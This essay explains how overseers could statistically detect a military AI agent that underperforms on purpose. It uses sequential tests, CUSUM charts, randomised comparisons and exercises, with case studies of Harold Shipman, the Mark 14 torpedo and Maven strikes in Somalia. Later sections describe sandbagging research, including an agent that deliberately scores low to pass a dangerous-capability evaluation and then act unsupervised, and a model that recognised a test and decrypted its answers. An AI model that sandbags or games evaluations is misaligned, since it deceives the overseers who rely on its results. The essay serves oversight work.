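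Pooling raw success rates across versions is also a mistake, because a newer model should usually be more capable. If the old baseline is 80 percent and a new version could get 86 percent right but gets 80, it matches that baseline while underperforming by six points. It is better to give each version its own baseline and pool the shortfalls, but a new version has no record from which to estimate that baseline.

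Engineers who assess driverless cars face a similar problem. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system safety mailing list, describes research that combines driving records with earlier evidence of safety and allows for changes to the car or its use. Strong claims are still hard to prove, according to the post. Earlier evidence can replace some of the missing cases, but only to the extent that it is good evidence.

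### Failures that happen once in a thousand

Some errors are so serious that an acceptable agent almost never makes them. Suppose an agent checks proposed strikes against a list of protected sites, such as hospitals, and at its best misses one protected site in 1,000. The overseer wants to know whether the rate has doubled to 2 in 1,000. An exact calculation shows that this takes about 9,100 scored cases. The formula above gives about 8,000, but it is unreliable when failures are this rare. An honest agent would miss about nine sites in 9,100 cases, and the overseer would raise an alarm at 15. At 240 scored cases a year, collecting that many would take 38 years.

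A larger increase is much easier to detect. If the rate rises tenfold, to 1 in 100, about 300 cases are enough to detect the change, and the alarm can be set at two misses. Statistics can therefore detect an agent that has become reckless about protected sites, but not one that misses one extra site in every thousand cases.

Safety researchers faced the same problem with driverless cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that the cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. This would have taken the fleets of the time tens and sometimes hundreds of years. In the United States, about one person died for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that they were at least as safe, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a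 death, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). A hundred cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

The 275 million comes from a rule that an overseer can apply to any rare failure. After n cases with no failures, the overseer can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 divided by n. To show that the strike-checking agent misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 sites, the overseer would need about 3,000 consecutive cases without a miss. A clean record of 100 cases shows only that the rate is probably below 3 percent. Car makers could speed up the test by putting more cars on the road, and 10,000 cars would cover the distance in about six weeks. A military unit can't carry out more real strikes just to test the agent.

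### How averages hide a drop in the cases that matter

An agent might do nearly all of its work honestly and underperform only when the stakes are high. Suppose that 60 of the unit's 600 judgments a year concern possible attacks, and that the agent's success rate falls from 80 to 60 percent on those but stays at 80 percent on the rest. Its overall rate falls only to 78 percent. Detecting that drop takes about 2,530 scored cases, which would take more than ten years to collect if 40 percent of judgments are resolved. If the overseer tests the judgments about attacks separately, 29 scored cases are enough. The unit scores 24 of these a year, so it would have enough in about 14 months.

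Testing groups separately makes small drops harder to detect. With 24 scored cases a year, the unit has an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop within a year only if the drop is about 22 points or more. Pooling 240 cases of all kinds would reveal a drop of 6.6 points, provided it affected all the work. High-stakes judgments may also resolve less often. If only 10 percent of judgments about attacks ever receive a score, the unit gets six scored cases a year and needs almost five years to collect 29.

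Testing more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the unit tests ten groups at 5 percent each, an honest agent has a 40 percent chance of triggering at least one alarm. The overseer can keep the overall risk near 5 percent by testing each group at 0.5 percent. Detecting a fall to 60 percent then requires about 52 cases instead of 29.

This is why the overseer should choose the groups before seeing any results. Otherwise the overseer may be tempted to pick whichever kind of case the agent did worst on, and some kind will always have the worst results. The overseer should also define the groups using only information that was available when the agent did the work. For example, "reports that mention troop movements near the border" is a usable group, but "reports that turned out to matter" is a poor one because the agent couldn't have known which those were.

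Researchers at Imperial College London have monitored English hospitals in this way since 2007. Each month they check deaths at every non-specialist acute hospital trust, separately for each of 122 diagnoses and procedures. They describe the system in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, and say its alerts were critical in triggering the first investigation of Stafford Hospital, where inquiries later found severe failings in emergency care. A single death rate for the whole hospital could have hidden a problem in one department.

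### Testing as the results arrive

An overseer who has to wait until 2030 for a test will want to check the results earlier. Using the ordinary test for these early checks is a mistake, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. The James Lind Library, which documents the history of fair tests in medicine, credits the statistician Klim McPherson with setting this out in two tables. With ten checks of accumulating data, each with a nominal 5 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 percent.

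Sequential tests are designed for checking the data repeatedly as results arrive. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each result, the overseer accepts the hypothesis that the agent is performing normally, rejects it, or waits for another result (Lauritzen, 2004, *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test*).

The choice depends on a running score. Suppose the unit wants to distinguish an 80 percent success rate from 60 percent. An error is twice as likely at 60 percent (40 percent against 20), so each error adds the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. A correct judgment is three-quarters as likely (60 against 80), so each one subtracts about 0.29. The unit raises the alarm if the score reaches 2.77, the logarithm of 80 percent power divided by the 5 percent false-alarm rate. It clears the agent if the score falls to −1.56,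 the logarithm of 20 divided by 95. Four errors in a row at the start trigger an alarm, and six correct judgments in a row at the start clear the agent. Lower error rates for the test move both limits further from zero. In *Severe head injury in children*, a study of death rates in intensive care, the limits were 2.9 for error rates of 5 percent each way and 4.6 for 1 percent.

To detect a fall in the agent's rate to 60 percent, this test takes on average about 18 cases if the rate has fallen and about 15 if the agent is honest, compared with 29 for the fixed test. To detect a fall to 75 percent, it takes on average about 258 cases if the rate has fallen and about 192 if the agent is honest, compared with 418. The unit would thus collect enough cases to detect the smaller fall in about 13 months on average instead of 21, but the 12-month lag would remain.

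Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer cases on average, whichever of the two rates being tested is the true one. In *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) calculated the saving in an idealised model where evidence accumulates continuously. If both kinds of error are equally likely, the average saving is always between 36 and 75 percent. It is 41 percent when each error rate is 20 percent and 51 percent when each is 5 percent. Savings near 75 percent require unrealistically small error rates. For the unit's unequal error rates of 5 and 20 percent, their formulas give an average saving of 38 percent if the agent is underperforming and 57 percent if it is honest.

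These are averages, and a particular test can run longer than the fixed one. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, even the average can exceed the fixed sample size when the true rate lies between the two rates the test compares. That doesn't happen with the unit's error rates. At a true rate of about 77.6 percent, the test would average roughly 300 cases, still fewer than the fixed test's 418. With error rates of 0.1 percent each way, though, it would average about 3,300 cases, compared with 2,650 for a fixed test.

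A more serious limitation is that Wald's test assumes a constant success rate from the first case. The hypothetical agent worked honestly for six months before it began to underperform. If the unit had kept updating the score instead of stopping the test and clearing the agent, 120 honest results would have lowered the score to about −11. If the agent's success rate had then fallen to 60 percent, it would have taken about 130 more results to trigger an alarm.

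A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this by never letting the score fall below zero, so that good work in the past can't offset bad work now. In a simple version, the unit could add 3 to the score for each error and subtract 1 for each correct judgment, unless the score is already zero. The ratio of 3 to 1 suits a fall in accuracy from 80 to about 70 percent. Two correct judgments at the start leave the score at zero. An error then raises it to 3, a correct judgment lowers it to 2, and two more errors bring it to 8.

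The overseer also has to choose the alarm level. The figures below for the two charts are average numbers of scored cases, assuming the score is zero when the drop begins. The figure for the fixed test is the number of cases it needs for 80 percent power. The fixed test also requires the overseer to know when the drop began.

| True success rate | Fixed test | Chart with alarm at 25 | Chart with alarm at 38 |
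|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent (honest) | 5 percent chance of a false alarm | A false alarm every 1,240 cases | A false alarm every 8,500 cases |
| 75 percent | 418 | 228 | 511 |
| 70 percent | 109 | 93 | 157 |
| 60 percent | 29 | 39 | 61 |

The lower alarm level seems to do very well against the five-point drop, but over 418 cases it has more than a one in four chance of a false alarm. The higher level reduces that chance to about 5 percent but takes longer than the fixed test in every row. The fixed test is faster because it assumes the overseer knows when the drop began, which in practice an overseer rarely will. A chart with the alarm at 25 would give the unit a false alarm about once every five years, which seems tolerable if the first response is only a closer look.

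The scores can also account for how difficult each case is. In *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, each patient's score depends on their expected risk of death. Let p be the expected chance of an error on a case, and R the factor by which the odds of an error would rise if the agent were underperforming. An error then adds the logarithm of R ÷ (1 − p + Rp), and a success adds the logarithm of 1 ÷ (1 − p + Rp), which is negative. With p at 20 percent and R at 2.67, these are 0.69 and −0.29, as in the earlier example. On a hard case, where even an honest agent would fail half the time, an error adds only 0.37 and a success subtracts 0.61. Someone has to estimate the difficulty before the outcome is known, because otherwise any failure can be explained by calling the case hard.

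### What the charts found in Harold Shipman's records

The best real test of these methods on deliberate harm comes from medicine. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered patients, most of them elderly women, for more than two decades, usually by injecting them with diamorphine. A public inquiry confirmed 215 victims and identified 45 probable ones. Each death could pass as natural, and the police did not arrest him until 1998.

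A 2003 analysis by David Spiegelhalter, Robin Kinsman, Olivia Grigg and Tom Treasure applied a version of the sequential test to Shipman's record. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that the analysis suggested he was detectable in theory at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest. Even that would have been late, since a woman he killed in January 1986 was the 65th victim the inquiry identified. Detection was possible only in theory because nobody was collecting death rates for individual doctors at the time. The data came from a later review by Richard Baker, who compared the number of death certificates Shipman had signed for people who died at home or in his practice with the number expected from other local doctors' records. Baker estimated 224 excess deaths among patients aged 65 or over, almost exactly the number of victims in that age group whom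 the inquiry later confirmed.

It was harder to work out how many innocent doctors would also have triggered an alarm. For the inquiry, *Following Shipman* (Aylin, Best and colleagues, 2003) applied CUSUM charts to 1,009 family doctors in five English health authorities, using routine records from 1993 to 1999. Death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors, even after adjustment for patients' ages, so the researchers widened the range they treated as normal. They also set the alarm levels to allow for testing so many doctors at once.

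Twelve doctors, including Shipman, triggered the alarm when it was set at a score of 3 and the charts were designed to detect a very large rise, four standard deviations above normal. An investigation found that many of the other 11 doctors' patients had died in care homes, which probably explained their figures. When the charts were designed to detect a rise of two standard deviations, 33 doctors triggered the alarm, again including Shipman. The researchers estimated that this setting would detect 97 percent of doctors with such a rise, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

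On these routine records, the alarm would have come only about 18 months before anyone raised concerns about Shipman, according to evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later investigation of murders at an English hospital. Part of the gap between 18 months and 13 years arises because the usable records began in 1993. Those records also counted all deaths among a doctor's patients, whereas Baker had looked at deaths at home or in the practice, where Shipman did most of his killing. *Could maths have caught Shipman?* (Thomas, 2003) reports that in the early 1990s about ten more of Shipman's patients died each year than expected, which was 1.7 standard deviations above normal. By 1998 the excess was nearly 40 deaths, or 6.6 standard deviations.

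The conditions for detecting Shipman were much better than those most overseers of military AI will have. Somebody records every death, usually within days, and a thousand other doctors provided a baseline. The hypothetical unit never learns the outcome of 60 percent of its agent's judgments, waits a year for the rest, and may have no comparable agent. Even in medicine the conditions were about to get worse, because health officials were proposing to register patients with practices instead of individual doctors, which would average one doctor's excess deaths with several colleagues' results.

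Spiegelhalter and Best still thought it would be feasible to monitor practices, given good data. They expected many alarms to come from faulty data or an unusual mix of patients, so they recommended using the charts as a screening tool and investigating each alarm cautiously, in several stages.

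## Separating sabotage from bad luck, enemy action and honest error

A statistical alarm shows an overseer only that an agent's results are worse than they should be. Someone still has to find out why, and people can argue for years over the cause of a large fault while the bad results accumulate. The US Navy argued this way over its main submarine torpedo in the Second World War. Nobody had sabotaged the torpedo, but the Navy faced the same question of whether the fault was in the system, its users or the circumstances.

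### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 torpedo had two exploders. A contact exploder was meant to set off the warhead when the torpedo struck a hull. A secret magnetic exploder was meant to sense a ship's magnetic field and set off the warhead underneath the ship, where the hull had no armour. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) reports that the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which developed the torpedo, fired only two live shots before it began production, and one failed. In other trials the bureau used a practice head filled with water, so that the torpedo would float afterwards, and set the torpedo to pass under the target ship. These trials tested neither the warhead nor the exploder, as the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal* points out.

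The torpedo failed as soon as the war began in December 1941. Submarines defending the Philippine island of Luzon fired at least 96 torpedoes in 45 attacks and sank three ships. On December 24, the captain of the USS Sargo fired 12 at four targets and missed with all of them, even though he fired the last four from a textbook position (Cox 2017, *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*). Captains reported that torpedoes ran too deep or struck ships without exploding.

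The bureau sent a team to Pearl Harbor in January 1942. A staff officer who was there recalled that the team's expert turned a steering gyroscope the wrong way round during a drill, apparently as a trap, and that the crew caught it. The expert found no fault in the crew's procedures but still blamed the submarines' crews in his report. The Navy removed a number of captains from command for supposed incompetence or timidity. Cox writes that the charge was true in some cases, so the bureau's explanation was at least plausible.

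Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines based in Australia, used a fishing net to test how deep American torpedoes ran. In June 1942 the crew of the USS Skipjack set a torpedo to run at ten feet and fired it from 850 yards, but it tore through the net at 25 feet, the Council of American Ambassadors reports. Over several shots, the torpedoes ran an average of 11 feet too deep. By then, submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance objected that Lockwood's men had balanced the test torpedoes wrongly, so he repeated the test and got the same result. The bureau conceded on August 1. Its own depth recorder had the same design error as the torpedo's depth control, so their readings matched even though both were wrong.

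Correcting the depth did not greatly increase sinkings, because many torpedoes now exploded too early. On April 9, 1943, the USS Tunny fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Seven would have hit but exploded before reaching the ships. The magnetic exploder sometimes reacted to the earth's own magnetic field, which varies from place to place. Lockwood, who now commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines, got the decisive evidence by combining his captains' reports with decoded Japanese messages that described premature explosions. On June 24 the fleet ordered crews to switch the magnetic exploders off.

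The number of duds then rose. In July the USS Tinosa crippled a large tanker and fired at it repeatedly under nearly perfect conditions. Eleven or twelve torpedoes failed to explode (accounts differ), and the captain kept his last one as evidence. On August 31, almost 21 months after the United States entered the war, the Navy fired three torpedoes at the underwater cliffs of Kahoolawe, an uninhabited Hawaiian island. Two exploded, and a diver recovered the third. Lockwood's staff also dropped dummy warheads onto a steel plate set at different angles, according to Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal*. These tests showed that a square hit could crush part of the contact exploder before it fired, while a glancing hit usually left it intact.

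Tests with a net, a cliff and a steel plate settled within days what hundreds of combat shots had not. One reason is that the torpedo had been defective from the start, so the Navy had no earlier period of good results to compare with. The defects also hid one another. When the crews fixed one, sinkings barely rose, which seemed to confirm that the torpedo was not to blame. And because square hits failed most often, a crew that aimed well could get worse results than one that aimed badly. The bureau had a motive to blame the crews, and the supplier of an AI agent would have a similar motive to blame its users.

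The wartime results were unreliable. In 1942 the submarines fired 1,442 torpedoes and claimed to have sunk 211 ships, but post-war analysis of Japanese records reduced this to 109, Defense Media Network reports. The correction raised the number of torpedoes fired per ship sunk from about seven to about 13. For the whole war, Lockwood claimed that submarines sank about 4,000 vessels, totalling 10 million tons. A joint Army-Navy committee credited them with 1,392 ships and 5.6 million tons, according to the Naval Submarine League, though HistoryNet gives 1,314 ships. Lockwood blamed defective torpedoes for most of the gap, presumably because crews mistook premature explosions for hits. Some captains had also secretly switched off the magnetic exploder, then exaggerated the size of their targets to justify firing more torpedoes at each.

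### What else can change an agent's results

An overseer investigating an AI agent has to consider at least five confounders. Each can hide real sabotage or make an honest agent look like a saboteur.

| Confounder | How it can imitate sabotage | How it can hide sabotage | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case difficulty | Harder cases arrive, and an honest agent fails more often | Easier cases arrive and offset the agent's poor work | A difficulty rating made before the outcome |
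| Enemy deception | False reports mislead an honest agent on important cases | Investigators blame the enemy for the agent's deliberate errors | The sources behind each judgment |
| Stale data | The agent gives an answer that was right a year ago | Investigators blame an old database for the agent's choice | The date of every input |
| Human users | Staff overrule good advice, or stop checking for errors | Staff correct the agent's errors before anyone scores them | The agent's output before and after editing |
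| Changes in the mission | Commanders accept more risk or pursue harder targets | A less demanding mission raises the scores | The date of every change in orders |

A modest increase in difficulty is enough to cause a false alarm. Suppose an honest agent is right 90 percent of the time on easy cases and 50 percent on hard ones. If a quarter of its cases are hard, it will be right 80 percent of the time overall. If the share of hard cases rises to three-eighths, its success rate will fall to 75 percent, even though it is as accurate as before on each kind of case.

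Human users can move the score in either direction. Suppose analysts catch half of an agent's errors before a report goes out. If the agent is right 80 percent of the time, 90 percent of the finished reports will be right. If the agent starts to underperform and is right only 60 percent of the time, 80 percent of the finished reports will still be right. An overseer who compared those reports with the agent's baseline of 80 percent would see no drop. But if analysts come to trust an honest agent and stop checking its work, the finished reports will get worse even though the agent hasn't changed.

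Users of Maven, the American targeting software, have gone to extremes of both distrust and trust. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, recounts that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. An officer who used a later version described agreeing with its conclusions in rapid succession ("Accept. Accept. Accept.").

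Even when investigators know what the software did, they may disagree about whose error it was. According to Shabibi, during a 2019 raid in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who says they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the error was made by the people who treated the vehicle as a threat, not by the software that detected it.

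People also make such errors without AI. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), which draws on an analysis of thousands of incidents, describes a pilot who connected a threat with the wrong location and hit civilians and friendly forces. Lawfare blames the strike on the school in Minab on the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, not on AI.

### Letting chance assign the cases

The most reliable way to deal with these confounders is to assign cases at random. A unit could randomly divide its cases between two models from different suppliers, or between a model and a human analyst. Hard cases, false reports, old maps and problems that nobody had thought to record would then be spread about equally between the two sides, and a change in the mission would affect both at the same time. If a model still did much worse, none of these would be a good explanation.

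This comparison assumes the two models don't share the fault. If both were built on the same parent model, they might both underperform, and the comparison would show no difference. A human analyst would be a more independent comparison, but works more slowly and has different strengths. The method also assumes people treat both models alike. If analysts distrust one model and check its drafts more carefully, its finished work will improve, so the unit should hide which model wrote each draft. Whoever scores the outcomes should look equally hard for both models' mistakes.

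The main drawback is that the unit needs more cases, because it now has to estimate two success rates. Distinguishing 80 percent from 60 percent takes about 64 scored cases for each model, compared with 29 when the baseline is already known. The hypothetical unit that scores 20 judgments a month would need more than six months of work to produce both sets, plus the year's wait for outcomes. Detecting a difference of five points would take about seven years of work.

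Randomly assigning cases to two models can't show that the worse one is underperforming on purpose, since the other may simply be more capable. The kinds of cases on which they differ give some indication. Suppose both models are right on 80 percent of routine cases, but on possible attacks one is right 60 percent of the time and the other 78 percent. Harder cases would have lowered both scores, so the first model's low score is probably due to something about the model itself. That could be sabotage, but the model may just be worse at judging attacks.

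Doctors generally randomise patients between two treatments only when they don't know which is better, and a similar rule would suit military work. Random assignment is acceptable for sorting routine reports, predicting when parts will fail, forecasting demand for supplies and drafting summaries, provided that people can catch serious mistakes in either group. It is not acceptable for checking whether proposed strikes endanger nearby civilians, because the law of armed conflict requires attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and an overseer who already suspects one model has reason to think its checks are worse. The same objection applies to warnings of an imminent attack and to medical evacuation.

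When a new agent is not yet available to every unit, armed forces can sometimes take the less dangerous step of choosing by lottery which units receive it first. The units still waiting then provide a comparison. The units in the lottery must do similar work, and a comparison of four or five units will be weak even if each handles many cases, because the units themselves differ.

### Giving two agents the same case

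If random assignment is too dangerous, the unit can give every case to both agents. Staff can then follow the more cautious of the two opinions. This also completely removes differences in difficulty between the agents' cases, because both work from the same facts.

Suppose two agents each judge the same 200 cases whose outcomes later become known:

| | Agent B right | Agent B wrong |
|---|---|---|
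| Agent A right | 140 | 10 |
| Agent A wrong | 30 | 20 |

Agent A is right in 150 of the 200 cases and agent B in 170. Only the 40 cases in which exactly one of them is right help to distinguish them, and B is right in 30 of those. If the agents were equally good, the 40 cases should split about evenly, and chance would give B 30 or more only about once in 900 times. If the unit had instead divided the 200 cases between the agents at random and found the same success rates of 75 and 85 percent, chance would produce a gap that large in B's favour about once in 26 times. Having both agents work every case therefore gives much stronger evidence from the same number of known outcomes.

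The 20 cases that both agents got wrong are also worth investigating. If the same false report or outdated map misled both, sabotage is less likely. Before the outcome is known, the overseer can see where the agents disagree and send those cases to an analyst first, although a disagreement doesn't show which agent is wrong.

To compare two suppliers' models on the same task, the unit has to pay for twice the computing, clear both models to handle the same secrets and find staff time to reconcile their answers. As with random assignment, the method fails if both models share a fault. It also works better for judgments than for actions, because two agents can both estimate whether a building is a barracks but can't both evict the same intruder from a network. If the models disagree about a strike and the commander holds back, nobody may ever learn which was right.

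### Comparing cases after the fact

Often nobody planned a comparison, and the overseer has only old records. The overseer can then match each of the agent's cases with a similar case that someone else handled, such as one with the same type of target, in the same region and with equally recent images. Matching takes little work if the records are good, but the overseer has to discard cases without a counterpart. Matching also can't show how much each contributor to a case affected the result. The auditors had this problem in the Gulf War, where different aircraft attacked the same targets.

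Matching assumes that the records include everything that affects both who got the case and how it turned out. Suppose the agent's success rate is still ten percentage points below the analysts' after matching, and its supplier objects that supervisors gave it more cases with contradictory sources, which nobody recorded. The overseer can calculate how uneven the assignment would have to be to explain the gap. If contradictory sources lower the success rate by 30 percentage points, they would have to be about 33 percentage points more common among the agent's cases, say 50 percent of them against 17 percent of the analysts'. Supervisors would probably remember an imbalance that large.

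A before-and-after comparison is the easiest method and usually the weakest. The overseer compares results from before and after a system arrived, and has to assume that nothing else important changed, which is seldom true in a war. The comparison is stronger if the overseer also has results for the same two periods from a similar unit that never received the system, because the overseer can then subtract the changes that affected both units.

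### US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars, which has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007, made a comparison of this kind in its November 2026 study. The study compares the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when, according to Manson's reporting, the US military introduced Maven's AI at an airbase in Somalia. The first three rows of figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the version that ran in The Intercept. The last row is calculated from those three.

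| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that AI reduced civilian harm. The headlines suggest that AI increased it, particularly The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), although the article acknowledges that other factors contributed to the rise.

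Most of the increase in deaths came from the higher number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. Maven may have contributed to the increase in strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5, is less certain. If those shares represent about nine and 31 strikes, chance alone would produce a rise that large roughly one time in seven.

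The rules for strikes also changed. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-level commanders approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each. Because the rules changed before Maven arrived, the "before" period includes some months under the looser rules, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

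It is also unclear how many of the later strikes involved AI. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven, and operators had at first disconnected the software. They later found it useful at times, although more than half of its detections were wrong, according to Kraus. A fairer study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes in the same months that did not, but outsiders lack the records, and the military may lack them too. Central Command's technology chief said that Maven had helped to identify targets for a wave of strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Airwars reports. The command later said it "did not know", according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026).

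Palantir, which supplies Maven's main software, replied that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Intercept's article included no response from the Pentagon. In earlier years, US Africa Command had given much lower casualty figures than Airwars. The Intercept (2019) reported that the command announced that a strike in April 2018 had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, then admitted a year later that a woman and a child were among the dead. In early 2020 the command still maintained that those were the only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, according to The Intercept (2020). Its internal documents recorded allegations that attacks in the first half of 2019 had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

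An overseer would therefore have to choose between counts of 79 deaths and two deaths before asking what caused them. The command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, though it announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in the first 11 months of 2026, according to DeCamp (2026), *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*.

The study supports its narrow conclusion that no benefit to civilians is visible. It can't show that Maven caused the additional deaths, and it provides no evidence of sabotage. An overseer with access to classified strike records could learn far more if someone had recorded, for each strike, whether the software was on, what it proposed and how the staff responded.

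### Telling intent from inability

After using a fair comparison to rule out outside causes, the overseer still has to determine whether the AI underperformed deliberately or was unable to do better.

Psychologists can sometimes tell faked memory loss from real memory loss by asking questions with two possible answers. A patient who remembers nothing will guess and get about half of them right. A patient who gets only 35 out of 100 right is probably recognising the correct answers and avoiding them, since a guesser would score that low less than twice in 1,000 attempts. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models told to underperform, and the models did not score below chance. A normal score on such a test therefore doesn't clear an agent. Few military judgments have a known success rate for guessing, and an enemy who plants convincing false reports can push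 an honest agent's score below that rate.

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) develops a statistical test that compares two explanations for a whole series of scores. In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain payoffs, like a gambler in front of several slot machines. In the paper, an AI agent makes the choices while evaluators test it for dangerous abilities. It performs 50 tasks, and each answer scores from 0 (completely safe) to 90 (extremely dangerous). If the total reaches a limit, the evaluators withdraw the agent. Otherwise they release it, and it can act unsupervised for a further period.

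The agent in this model wants to act dangerously, so it values high scores, but it also wants to survive the test. Dyer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a perfectly rational agent will choose weaker actions than it could. Their test is the ratio between the probability of the observed scores if the agent were following that strategy and their probability if it were incompetent and always took its weakest action. In their example, the strongest action scores 90 in 75 percent of cases and the weakest does so in 1 percent. A single 90 is therefore 75 times as likely with the strongest action as with the weakest, and two in a row are 5,625 times as likely. The default assumption is that the agent is underperforming on purpose, which is rejected only if the scores fit incompetence much better.

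In simulations with 10,000 series of scores for each explanation, the test separated the two explanations almost perfectly when the limit was 500 points. When the limit was 100, the test became almost useless once the agent had enough to gain from its release, because both explanations then predicted nearly the same scores. Dyer and colleagues suggest that evaluators keep the agent from knowing how strict the limit is or how long it might later operate freely.

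To use the test, the evaluator has to know how each possible action tends to score, including the best the agent can do, which is usually the point in dispute. The evaluator also has to know what the agent wants and what limit it believes applies, and has to assume that it plans perfectly. The test's model of incompetence is very simple, too, since a real weak agent would get some tasks right and others wrong. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that advanced agents may not behave as the model predicts, and their experiments involved no language models. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a British government study by the AI Security Institute, tested ten detection methods on language models. It reports mixed success and concludes that current methods may not be reliable enough.

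A military overseer could still compare how well different explanations fit an agent's record. Suppose an agent has made 20 errors across equal numbers of routine and high-stakes cases of similar difficulty. If it merely lacks ability, the errors should split about evenly between the two. The overseer might guess in advance that a saboteur would make 80 percent of its errors in the high-stakes cases. If 16 of the 20 errors occurred there, the record would be about 47 times as likely under sabotage as under inability. With 14, it would be only about three times as likely.

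Even a ratio of 47 is not evidence against explanations that the overseer left out. An enemy has good reason to concentrate false reports on the high-stakes cases, and an honest agent would then show the same pattern of errors as a saboteur. To check this, the overseer can give the same inputs to an independent model. If that model makes the same mistakes, enemy deception is the more likely cause. If it doesn't, the next step is to find out whether the first agent can do better.

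## Using exercises and simulations in place of real results

An overseer can give an agent cases with known answers to find out whether it can do better. Few such cases arise in war, but the organisers of an exercise can create as many as their budget allows. Because they write the enemy's orders, they know whether an attack is coming and which reports about it are false. They can repeat a case with another agent, or change the weather and keep everything else the same. They also know the answer at once, instead of a year or more later.

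Suppose the ranking agent from the opening example has ranked most of a year's important reports too low for anyone to read. The overseer then gives it invented reports of the same kind, and it ranks nearly all the important ones in the top forty. The agent evidently can do the task, so the overseer can focus on how the exercise differs from the real work. If the agent ranks the invented reports badly too, it may be incapable, or it may be performing below its ability in both cases.

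### Designing the exercise

The organisers have to choose a format, someone to play the enemy, a scoring method and a number of runs. The numbers of trials in this table are rough estimates.

| Format | How the organisers know the truth | Trials | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live exercise with real units | They give both sides their orders | A few a year | Cost and peacetime safety rules |
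| Instrumented range | Sensors record every position and shot | Dozens to hundreds | Limited space and imitation enemy equipment |
| Wargame or simulation | Rules or software decide each outcome | One to millions | Any error in the rules also distorts the score |
| Replay of old cases | The real outcome has since emerged | As many as the records allow | The agent may already know the answer |

A live exercise is the best way to see how tired staff with bad radio links use an agent's advice, but nobody can stage one for every situation. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible", according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), so the office also relies on simulations and wants testers to compare the simulations' predictions with the results of physical tests.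 DOT&E also finds that open-air ranges cannot fully test long-range attacks by networked systems.

Replaying past cases needs few resources and uses real inputs, but the agent may have seen the answers in training or be able to find them online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to find obscure facts on the web, and sometimes recognised the test and decrypted its answers. A unit should therefore replay cases without internet access and prefer events that happened after the model's training ended. Replay is also better for testing judgments than actions. If the agent proposes striking a different building from the one the commander struck, the records can't show what would have happened.

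The choice of who plays the enemy can decide an exercise's result. In the summer of 2002 the US armed forces held Millennium Challenge, an exercise that cost about $250 million and combined real troops with computer simulation. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side, Red. He sent orders by motorcycle courier, so the American side, Blue, had no radio messages to intercept. He then attacked Blue's fleet with cruise missiles and small boats. In the simulation, the attack sank 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier.

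The controllers refloated the ships and carried on. They also made Red expose its air defences and forbade it to shoot at the aircraft that carried Blue's troops. Van Riper gave up command in protest, and Blue won. The command that ran the exercise later acknowledged that it had restricted Red so much that the ending was scripted. It had a practical reason, since thousands of real troops had only a short time to practise a landing.

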